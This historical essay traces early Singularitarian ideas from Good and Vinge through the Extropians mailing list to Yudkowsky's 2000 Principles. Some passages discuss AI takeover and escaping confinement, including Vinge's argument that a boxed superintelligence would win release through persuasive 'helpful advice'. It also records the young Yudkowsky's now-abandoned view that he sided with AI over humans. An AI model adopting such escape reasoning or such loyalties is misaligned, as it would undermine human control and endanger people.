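# What the early Singularitarians believed about self-improving AI and a good Singularity, and how those beliefs changed

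## Where the idea of the Singularity came from and who took it up

The Singularity is the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change that would follow. In the 1990s a small group, many of whom knew each other from an internet mailing list, came to expect it within a few decades and to want it. They were transhumanists, meaning they thought people may and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and the present level of human intelligence. They differed from other transhumanists in believing that the Singularity would come through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI uses each improvement to its design to make further improvements and soon far surpasses humans. By 2000 some of them called themselves Singularitarians, meaning people who think that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work towards it, and Eliezer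 Yudkowsky, then about twenty, had written a set of Singularitarian Principles. Over the next quarter of a century some of the group kept these beliefs and others revised them, including Yudkowsky, who eventually called for a halt to the work he had wanted to speed up.

The Singularitarians took the idea of the Singularity from earlier writers. A British statistician made the argument in the 1960s, and an American mathematician who wrote science fiction gave the name its present sense.

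### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good had worked beside Alan Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park. In 1951, Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good described how this could happen in an IBM research report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

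Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described the process as an engineering project. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With much more money, the builders could go from the lizard to a baby, and with slightly more, to a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He also wanted only one such machine to exist in the end, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

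The version that everyone quotes is that of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is one short paragraph, and its steps are these:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
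4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Writers who quote the paragraph tend to drop the proviso, as Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The proviso is odd because Good relied on the machine to tell its builders how to control it. The machine would therefore need to be docile before anyone had learned how to keep it that way.

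In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed the argument from three premises: there will be AI of at least human level; soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the last premise. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better one than people could. Since people made the first machine, it can design one better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

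Chalmers's argument requires that intelligence be a single quantity on which different systems can be compared. It also holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of motivation to build such systems, or active prevention. His timescales were loose, with centuries allowed for the first premise and decades for each of the other two. The Singularitarians wanted a much stronger conclusion. Good's five steps don't specify how big each improvement is or how long it takes. If the gains shrink from one round to the next, the machines could keep improving without ever becoming much more intelligent.

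A separate argument, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, concerns speed. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the processors. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) adds up to four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physical limits would stop the series, but he thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits. He also distinguished this "speed explosion" from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. For example, designers could become faster without becoming more intelligent.

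Neither argument shows that the outcome would benefit people, but Good still wanted the machine built soon. His 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Barrat links this urgency to the Cold War and to Good's experience of machines that had helped win the Second World War. In 1998, in a biographical note for a computing society award, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat had counted Good among the optimists until he got a copy from Good's assistant.

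### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a talk to the USENIX computing conference in 2005 he traced his own case for the Singularity to a one-page opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The text that spread it was a paper for a NASA symposium ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The word itself was older. John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an "essential singularity" in human history, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress getting ever faster. For Vinge superhuman intelligence was the whole point, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. (Later writers used the word in still other senses, which Yudkowsky sorted into three schools in 2007.)

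Vinge saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer might become so close that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

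The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected change to come quickly once superhuman intelligence existed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such trials at far higher speeds would be roughly as far ahead of us as we are of animals. He wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and he predicted in his abstract that the human era would end shortly after the first superhuman intelligence. He allowed that this might never happen. If single neurons compute much more than most people assumed, he wrote, the hardware of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short of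 a brain, and hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s.

But Vinge thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so a country that forbids one ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also thought confinement would fail. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules and examining what they produced. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that an hour for them would be more than a century for the prisoner. Eventually the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would then favour machines without them.

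This left little of Good's proviso. Vinge admired Good's account of the runaway but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, an ultraintelligent machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He thought human extinction was one possible outcome, and perhaps not the scariest. People would still have some influence over the "initial conditions", but as with an avalanche, a small push could matter a great deal and nobody could be sure which push was the right one. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer path but ended up unconvinced, because humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition and a mind built from nothing might be more benign. Even the best outcome he could imagine seemed to him too strange for the ordinary categories of good and evil.

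### The Extropians

Many of the people who took up Vinge's idea did not share his unease. They were Extropians, followers of a transhumanist philosophy that Max More, an Englishman who had moved to California, developed from the late 1980s. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy and stood for intelligence, vitality and the capacity to grow. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) writes that the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* appeared in the late summer of 1988, in fifty copies, and that the first conference was held in 1994. The movement had a playful side. The Observer (1995) described T-shirts, a special handshake and a greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), and reported that More had changed his name from Max O'Connor and that other members had also taken new names.

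More kept the creed in numbered versions, and it matters which one a person quotes. Version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (1996) has five principles:

- Boundless Expansion: more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan, and growth into the universe without end.
- Self-Transformation: continual moral, intellectual and physical improvement of oneself, including changes to one's own brain.
- Dynamic Optimism: positive expectations that lead to action, as opposed to faith that things will turn out well.
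- Intelligent Technology: science and technology as the means of getting past natural limits.
- Spontaneous Order: decentralised, voluntary coordination, with the free market as the model.

The initials spell BEST DO IT SO. Version 3.0, which More published in 1998, has seven principles and drops the acronym. More changed Boundless Expansion to Perpetual Progress because, as he explained to the list in 2000, the old name had suggested growth for its own sake, a plan to "pave over the universe". He also dropped Spontaneous Order. In an August 1996 message, he had called it confusing to anyone without the theoretical background and worried that it might imply approval of every spontaneous order, whatever it produced. He planned to replace it with Self-Ownership, but by October 1998 he had settled on Open Society.

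The politics were libertarian, and the earlier version stated them bluntly. In it, More listed democracy with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as things humanity was leaving behind as it moved towards a system of autonomous agents coordinated by markets. He told a journalist, whose article ran in the Ottawa Citizen (1995), that private ownership of the air might help against pollution. An information sheet he sent out in 1997 offered readers of the magazine advice on how to abolish income tax. Version 3.0 is milder, and More accepts there that Extropians could pursue their goals in many kinds of open society. His position on dangerous technology did not change. In both versions he favours "careful and cautious development" and, in the same sentence, refuses to "stifle evolutionary advancement".

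Still, Extropianism was not a Singularity movement. In version 2.6, More mentioned a Singularity once, as something that accelerating progress leads to "in the eyes of some of us". In the 1998 version he kept the acceleration but cut the Singularity, and listed artificial intelligence as one of fifteen technologies that would speed up the transformation. Parts of the creed are in tension with the idea of a superintelligence that solves everyone's problems. Extropians were supposed to become posthuman themselves, and More warned that faith in rescue by an outside force makes people passive. He also denied that any group of experts could understand and control a whole society.

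The arguments about all this took place on the Extropians mailing list, which the Extropy Institute founded in 1991. The public archive starts only in the summer of 1996, when the list moved to a new server, so most of its first five years are out of reach. What survives is still enormous. The programmer who built *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counted about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, before adding the successor list. The same page reproduces Wikipedia's roll of notable members:

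- Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*
- the economist Robin Hanson
- Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who all worked on digital money before Bitcoin
- Julian Assange, later of WikiLeaks
- Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil
- Yudkowsky

A person's presence on that list is little evidence of how much they wrote, and even less of what they believed. Their interests also varied widely. One 1993 issue of *Extropy* includes "Pigs in cyberspace" by the roboticist Hans Moravec, along with articles by Finney on electronic cash and More on transforming oneself.

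Goertzel, who knew several of these people, picked out Yudkowsky as the one whose thinking centred on the Singularity. While others worked on life extension, robots or nanotechnology, Yudkowsky wanted to build a computer smarter than humans and let it work out the rest.

In 1993 the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of advanced robots. Moravec answered that these effects were largely irrelevant, since people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but he thought the Extropians paid strangely little attention to how the benefits would reach people who were not at the forefront, and he doubted how seriously they took the question.

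### Six commitments

From Good, Vinge and the Extropians, and partly in reaction against them, the Singularitarians put together a programme with six parts:

1. Self-improvement will be fast, so that an AI able to redesign itself will soon be far beyond human ability.
2. Great intelligence will be good, or will find out what is good.
3. Sooner is better, because people suffer and die while they wait.
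4. A small group of activists should build the AI, without waiting for governments or large companies.
5. Nobody should try to suppress dangerous technology.
6. The benefit must reach everyone, including people who had no part in the work and no wish to change themselves.

Few people held all six. In 1965, Good wanted the machine built early and expected an intelligence explosion, but he thought the outcome would be good only if the machine was docile. Vinge agreed that the change would be fast. He thought trying to suppress it was hopeless, though that did not mean he thought it wrong, and he would have preferred to view the change from a distance of a thousand years.

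## The case for reaching the Singularity as fast as possible, and the first replies, 1996 to 1999

The call for speed goes back to "Staring into the Singularity", a web page by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, announced it in *Sites*, a message to the Extropians list on 18 November. The page was meant to convey how incomprehensible a being smarter than a human would be, and to explain why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. It also contained an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He called it interim because he didn't claim to know what life was for, and he wanted to build something that could find out.

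No copy from that month seems to survive. The version people now read is Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, revised on 27 May 2001. A commenter on *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, could find nothing earlier than a revision from 2000. The revisions matter because the forecasts differ. In a passage that Robin Hanson copied to the list in September 1998, computers reach human equivalence around 2035, whereas Chalmers, writing in 2010, cites the page for a singularity by 2021. The most reliable evidence of what the original said is therefore the messages of late 1996 in which Yudkowsky quoted and defended it.

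In one of them, from 3 December, Yudkowsky repeated his definition of smartness as the measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He then imagined a mind one step up that would find anything people can invent obvious, and anything they can only just comprehend obvious in retrospect. It would take in all human knowledge at once, as a person takes in a picture. He thought that engineers with enough computing power could build such a mind, and that it could then develop better ways of thinking. He called these beings Powers, a word from Vinge's fiction.

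### The doubling argument

The page's argument for a sudden Singularity was the speed explosion that Chalmers traces to Solomonoff. In it, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on with every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the whole series takes four years. The researchers are eight times as fast after three and a half years. They are about a thousand times as fast a day and a half before the four years are up, and all the remaining doublings happen in that day and a half.

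A physical limit on computing would keep speed from becoming infinite but would barely change the timetable. If no computer could ever run more than a thousand times faster than the first ones, the researchers would still reach that limit in about four years. Chalmers, who accepts that such limits exist, also combines the argument with Good's. If each generation of machines were 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast, and physics set no limit, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

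The argument depends on every doubling taking the same two years of working time. If each doubling instead takes r times as much work as the one before, the total is 4/(2 − r) years, so an r of 1.5 gives eight years instead of four. If r is 2, every doubling takes two calendar years, and the result is ordinary exponential progress with no explosion.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had worked out a more careful version, which included money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. He assumed that:

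- the community grows at the rate dc/dt = R·x, so cheaper computing buys more researchers;
- computing gets cheaper at the rate d(ln x)/dt = A·c, so more researchers bring the cost down faster.

He chose A so that a community of constant size would double x every four years, the rate he took as normal. Together the equations give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Because of the squared term, c goes to infinity at a finite date for any positive R. That date is about four and a half years away if a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), and about eleven years away if it buys a tenth as much.

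Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that when one appears in science, it usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since that had so far required a series of new inventions, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He instead estimated growth of at least a hundredfold over the eleven years. He compared the effect to relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. He thought people would be foolish to use any technology that the machines could not explain to them, and he did not urge anyone to hurry.

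### Why a superintelligence was supposed to find the meaning of life

Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying was moral. He told the list that people justify most goals by other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch that evolution has made unpleasant. He thought the chain ought to end in a goal that justifies itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. Since this goal would depend on nothing else, he expected it to be the same for every observer. He thought any mind that questioned all its goals would adopt the interim goal of finding it.

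He gave a fuller version of the argument years later, in Yudkowsky's essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), as a report of what he had believed in 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero. That possibility adds the same amount to every option, so it drops out of any calculation of what to do.
3. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is.
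4. Humans have argued about the question for millennia without settling it, so it is probably too hard for them, and a superintelligence is better placed to answer it.
5. So we should build a superintelligence.

The argument came with a reply to anyone who feared the machine would exterminate humanity. According to this reply, such a person must think either that extermination is right, and so have no grounds to object to it, or that nothing is right, and so have no grounds to object to anything.

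Yudkowsky warned in the essay that he was working from memory, but his *Singularity Analysis* (1998) supports his recollection. In it, he gave "life is meaningless" a moderate probability and said that he didn't worry about it because it cancels out.

The cancellation is sound. If p is the probability that life has a meaning, the expected value of an option is p times its value in that case, plus (1 − p) times zero. The last term is the same for every option, so it can't change which one is best, however small p is. Yudkowsky later noticed that the argument would work equally well with 100 in place of zero.

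Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought of utility as a sort of stuff, a property that outcomes have in themselves. He therefore considered only a world in which outcomes have value for any mind and a world in which nothing matters. He mistakenly left out a third possibility, that outcomes matter to people because of what people care about, although no fact about value would move every mind. In that case, human extinction would be terrible by human standards, but a superintelligence might have no reason to avoid it. This possibility does not cancel out of the decision, because the options differ in value, and it is the one in which haste is most dangerous.

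The argument also depends on the superintelligence acting on what it discovers. Yudkowsky had thought of "should" as pure compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be compelled to do it. He took it for granted that people mean the same thing by "right". A well-known objection was that no "ought" can be derived from logic alone. He answered that a similar argument would prove that nothing exists, since every real thing seems to come from some other real thing. He concluded that morality, existence and consciousness were connected problems beyond the range of human concepts, which gave him another reason to want a superintelligence.

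Yudkowsky expressed more doubt in his 1996 messages than in the essay. On 2 December he admitted that he couldn't rule out Powers that were not bound by ethics. He thought that whether a Power obeyed the ethics it had worked out would depend on how far it could redesign itself and how its pleasure centres fitted into the rest of its mind. He believed that any Power smart enough to be a serious threat would be bound by ethics, but he called this "just my professional opinion".

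In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but he no longer took this to mean that he would survive and become one. He now thought they might take humanity apart for spare atoms, perhaps only for efficiency. He said his commitment would be much the same whether the probabilities were 0% or 90%. This was consistent with his argument, which counts a superintelligence that kills everyone for good reasons as a success.

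Yudkowsky was just as frank in a comment he wrote that year for a discussion that Hanson organised: "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." He also acknowledged a case that his argument had left out, writing that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality was arbitrary, dependent on the observer and rooted in evolution. He dismissed this possibility with a rule that rational goals, even hypothetical ones, take precedence over arbitrary goals. But someone who thinks that morality consists only of human values has no reason to accept that rule. Yudkowsky gave up the argument in the early 2000s.

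### The "Singularity-worship" thread

The Extropians began to object within two weeks of the announcement. On 2 December, Eric Watt Forste, a list member who worked on how ideas spread, opened a thread called *Singularity-worship* (Forste, 1996). He quoted Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, who had written "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!" Sandberg complained that many on the list saw the Singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself". He thought there was no more support for it than for the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat, and he asked for a well-researched paper. Forste agreed. He pointed out that nobody could agree on what the Singularity was, when it would happen or whether it would be good, and he suggested that people who wanted to do something useful might look at free software.

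Another programmer, James Rogers, thought the idea had become an excuse to do nothing and leave the work to the Singularity. He recommended acting as though the Singularity would never happen. Later that month, Hara Ra remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology.

Yudkowsky had replied at length on 2 December, the day Forste opened the thread. He divided problems into those that people had to solve before the Singularity and those that could wait until after it. The first group included intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology and AI. The second included whether the Singularity was a good thing and whether the Powers would be ethical, and he thought short answers to these questions would do for now. He did not consider this passive, since he was telling people to create transhumans as soon as possible and let them handle the remaining problems.

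In that message he ranked practical enhancement of human intelligence first and AI last. He doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI. By September 1998 he was telling the list that, with as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI of transhuman ability within five years. He still wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, but he had completely changed his mind about the fastest route.

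Yudkowsky's most persistent critic was Damien Sullivan, who wrote from a Caltech address. Even before the thread started, Sullivan had doubted that he would want to help Yudkowsky publicise the Singularity, because the outcome might depend on who triggered it. He thought everyone would die if Nazi scientists did, whereas "nice" people might spare him or even upgrade him. This concern is hard to reconcile with the view that any sufficiently intelligent mind will find the same right answer.

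Sullivan also asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer. "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me," he wrote. He accepted that Powers might invent things people never could in practice. But he suspected that there was a limit to what can be understood, and that humans had already reached it. He compared this to the way a slow computer can run any program a fast one can, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky answered that a human who needed billions of years to simulate a thought did not understand it in any sense that mattered.

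On 9 December Sullivan pointed out that Yudkowsky did not know what the Meaning was, yet assumed that a Power which discovered it would be ethical. Yudkowsky had also said that if human lives had no objective meaning he didn't, ethically speaking, care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. Sullivan replied, "I care". Yudkowsky's argument had not considered that people could have a stake in the outcome even if their lives had no objective meaning.

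The argument over passivity continued. Peter McCluskey, another list member, said the idea of the Singularity was one of the most powerful motivators he knew. He wrote that the more sudden the change, the easier it was to imagine one person determining whether friendly or hostile beings would dominate the future. Sandberg guessed that 95% of people would react the other way, because they would be frightened to think that an individual could decide the whole future. In August 1997 Yudkowsky conceded the point and asked how to present the idea better. Sandberg advised him to stress that people could influence which kind of singularity they got. A small elite might leave everyone else behind, everyone might merge into one mind, or many new kinds of beings might appear. This advice conflicted with Yudkowsky's page, which had told readers not to bother with what came after the Singularity.

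### The 1998 discussion of Vinge

The criticism became more systematic in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any single claim. He invited 34 people, including Good, Drexler, Minsky and Moravec, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

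Nick Bostrom thought people were using the word "Singularity" for three different things. He called them Verticality (technological change becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (someone creates a mind beyond the human level) and Unpredictability (nobody can know what comes next). Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but one could be true without the others. With superintelligence but no nanotechnology, for example, the world might still change radically in a short time, though nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that it would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

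Bostrom objected most to Unpredictability. Anyone who believed that nothing could be known about the world after the Singularity would have no reason to steer towards a good one, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. Bostrom thought people could predict quite a lot. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that whoever built it could influence its values, and that the superintelligence would then arrange matter to realise those values as fully as possible. Someone who knew the builders' values could therefore predict the broad outcome, even if the details were hard to compute or imagine.

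This led him to an early statement of what he later called orthogonality, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He wrote that it was a mistake to think a sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and choose a worthy goal for itself. That might be a human tendency, if even that, but a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible.

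In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that superintelligences would be better than people at working out the ultimate good, more likely to be influenced by it and better able to bring it about. Bostrom's park bench example contradicts the claim about influence. If Bostrom was right, a superintelligence could know everything about ethics and still go on making benches. The example didn't alarm him in 1998, though. He added that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine, and that a superintelligence would get unintended values only if its makers made a serious mistake, but he didn't discuss how likely such a mistake was.

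Yudkowsky drew the opposite practical lesson from the danger of badly chosen goals. He pointed out that an order to "serve humans" fails if the AI's idea of "serve" can drift until it includes extermination. He therefore wanted to give an AI no fixed goals and let it work out its own by logic. If its reasoning went wrong, he expected it to lose all its goals and do nothing. This safeguard works only if logic can supply goals. If Bostrom was right, they have to come from somewhere else, and a builder who declines to choose them leaves the problem unsolved.

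Other commentators also rejected the idea that nobody can see past the Singularity. Sandberg had distinguished three versions of it: a transformation into something more than human, a point at which progress starts to slow down, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The writer Damien Broderick, in his own comment, quoted Sandberg's warning that the first was the most dangerous. Sandberg thought people who believed in it tended to end every discussion by saying that nobody could predict anything, much as religious believers appeal to the will of God, and to see the event as an all-powerful destiny they were helpless to change. He was still arguing this in January 1999, when he called the Singularity with a capital S "a meme gone bad" and asked for better analyses of the future.

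Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, added that physics and computer science already limit what any mind can do. For instance, faster-than-light signals would allow messages into the past, and computer scientists had proved that some problems have no efficient solution even on a quantum computer. He also doubted that superintelligent machines would want to dominate people, noting that "Feynman never ran for President". Hanson said that goldfish don't understand humans because they can't handle abstractions, but that people can handle them and already know a good deal about possible minds.

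### Hanson's and More's economic doubts

Hanson mainly disputed how fast the change would be. He argued that people usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. He thought many people assumed instead that the task would stay equally hard, so that an engineer that redesigned itself to be 1% smarter would find the next 1% easier. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the gains from further schooling eventually shrink. Factory workers get more productive with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen at a steady rate for a century. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades, yet progress in chips had not sped up, because the chips had become harder to design. Difficulty had grown about as fast as ability, and when that happens, the doublings in the series never start to come faster.

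Hanson also argued that if smarter or faster minds reduce the cost of some kinds of work, output jumps once, but doesn't necessarily grow at a faster rate afterward. He accepted that growth might speed up as the world economy got bigger, but this had been happening for millennia, and he saw no reason to expect more than a continuation of that trend.

During the list debate he turned to "Staring into the Singularity", which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He asked why, if computers improve faster when more minds work on them, their doubling time had not fallen to match the tripling of the world's population since 1930. He also asked whether anyone would expect doubling the number of researchers next year to halve the doubling time.

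Yudkowsky conceded the arithmetic, replying that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback and that it did not describe a plausible course of events. (He later marked the page obsolete, as Chalmers notes, and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.) But he still defended the conclusion. Hanson's evidence came from a world in which human minds stayed the same while their tools improved, and Yudkowsky argued that it would stop being a guide once technology could improve the minds themselves. History could not settle that question, because nobody had yet observed a researcher who could rewrite its own brain. He returned to it in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), written during a later debate with Hanson, where he asked how much faster Intel's engineers would work if they had computers from the future.

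Max More was sure that somebody would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that much greater intelligence would follow at once. He pointed out that the world already contained billions of human-level minds, and its cognitive scientists had not made anybody much smarter. Machines that merely thought faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

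More also argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than it was. Businesses had used computers for decades before economists could see much effect on productivity, because companies first had to reorganise their work. He expected progress to accelerate, but without a sudden break, and wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity". In 2025 he returned to the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, where he published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity".

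In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky said the best objection anyone had raised was More's doubt about the jump from human-level AI. He answered by relating the AI's intelligence, the efficiency of its program and the power of its hardware. A more intelligent AI can write itself a more efficient program, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. The process sustains itself if each gain in intelligence leads to another at least as large, and stalls if the gains shrink.

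More's objection then becomes the claim that the process might stall at the human level. Yudkowsky admitted that this was a reasonable guess, since nearly all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which could be a sign of a barrier for every kind of mind. But he pointed out that genes and the growth of the embryo design human brains without using human intelligence, so the human level is weak evidence of where a program that rewrites itself would get stuck. He expected an AI to stall earlier, while it still couldn't understand its own architecture, and then to shoot past the human level. A machine with human abilities would have other advantages too. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov able to check a million moves in a fraction of a second whenever he wondered about one. Still, he conceded twice that More could be right, and he allowed that an AI might remain at the human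 level for up to ten years.

This answered only half of More's case. The other half was that the outside world would slow a superintelligence down. Yudkowsky replied that nanotechnology would let it build whatever it needed without waiting for anyone, though he told the list that he had only an amateur's grasp of the field and was trusting Drexler. More himself had said that physical change would take time unless mature nanotechnology and robotics arrived first. So they disagreed less about economics than about whether a superintelligence would have molecular machines from the start.

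Sandberg doubted that one group would pull far ahead of everyone else. He noted that new technologies were spreading through society faster than they used to, and that a small group would lack the expertise to lead in every field at once. Nuclear weapons had not given the United States control over everyone else. He thought superintelligence would also emerge amid prior research, early prototypes and rival teams, so its first owner probably couldn't dominate the world.

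In a relaxed reply, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than any before. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff starting in networks of many small processors. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their software. Hanson, who had hoped for a definite theory that the group could test, gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and was not willing to defend his opinions about how soon or how fast.

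## The Singularitarian Principles of 2000

In April 1999, seven months after the debate about Vinge, Yudkowsky set up a mailing list for people who wanted to act. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians that its members would pool their time, brains, influence and money to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He ruled out any discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle, and nearly all discussion of philosophy and ethics. He would approve each member himself, and he expected to relax the standard of dedication to admit any millionaire who thought they might be interested. A few days later, Yudkowsky (1999) explained in *Singularitarians policy* that people who were merely curious could read a weekly summary instead.

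Yudkowsky (2000) then set out nine principles for this group in *The Singularitarian Principles*. They are dated 1 January 2000, the same day he announced, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), a plan for building the AI. The surviving text is an extended edition, version 1.0.2, which he revised on 19 April 2001. By then his views had begun to change, and in October 2000 he had said on the Extropians list that the Principles needed revision.

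The text therefore mixes older and newer passages. In one, he hopes that activity will pick up shortly with the creation of the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit he helped to found. A note in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) says the institute was created in July 2000, so he probably wrote that passage around then or earlier. Elsewhere he treats "Friendly AI", his term for an AI deliberately designed to have and keep goals good for people, as something already invented.

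### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, an Extropian, had coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky credited him in a glossary entry he sent to the Extropians list in December 2001. In a later remark, quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, Yudkowsky said that when he decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it.

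Yudkowsky redefined both halves of the word "Singularitarian." "Singularity" now referred to the event rather than the idea, and the ending meant an active advocate rather than a believer. The term no longer covered people who were sure a Singularity was coming but did nothing about it, though it did cover those who thought it unlikely but worked to improve the odds. He treated activism as a matter of degree, rating helping when a chance arose at 25%, looking for chances at 50%, and planning and creating them at 80%. He admitted that many members might for now only be waiting for something to do.

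The activist sense didn't last. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* lists several looser uses, including a chapter of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", which describes his own vision of technology improving the world. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". More recently, the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru made the word part of "TESCREALism", their label for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. According to Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the word there means the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. This is close to what Plus meant in 1991.

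### What the definition requires

In an early draft, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle an absolute test of who was a Singularitarian, one that would apply even to an AI. Most of the principles then needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He kept four as absolute tests and called them definitional: Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism. The other five are Apotheosis, Solidarity, Intelligence, Independence and Nonsuppression. They describe what most Singularitarians thought, but a person could reject one and still be a Singularitarian.

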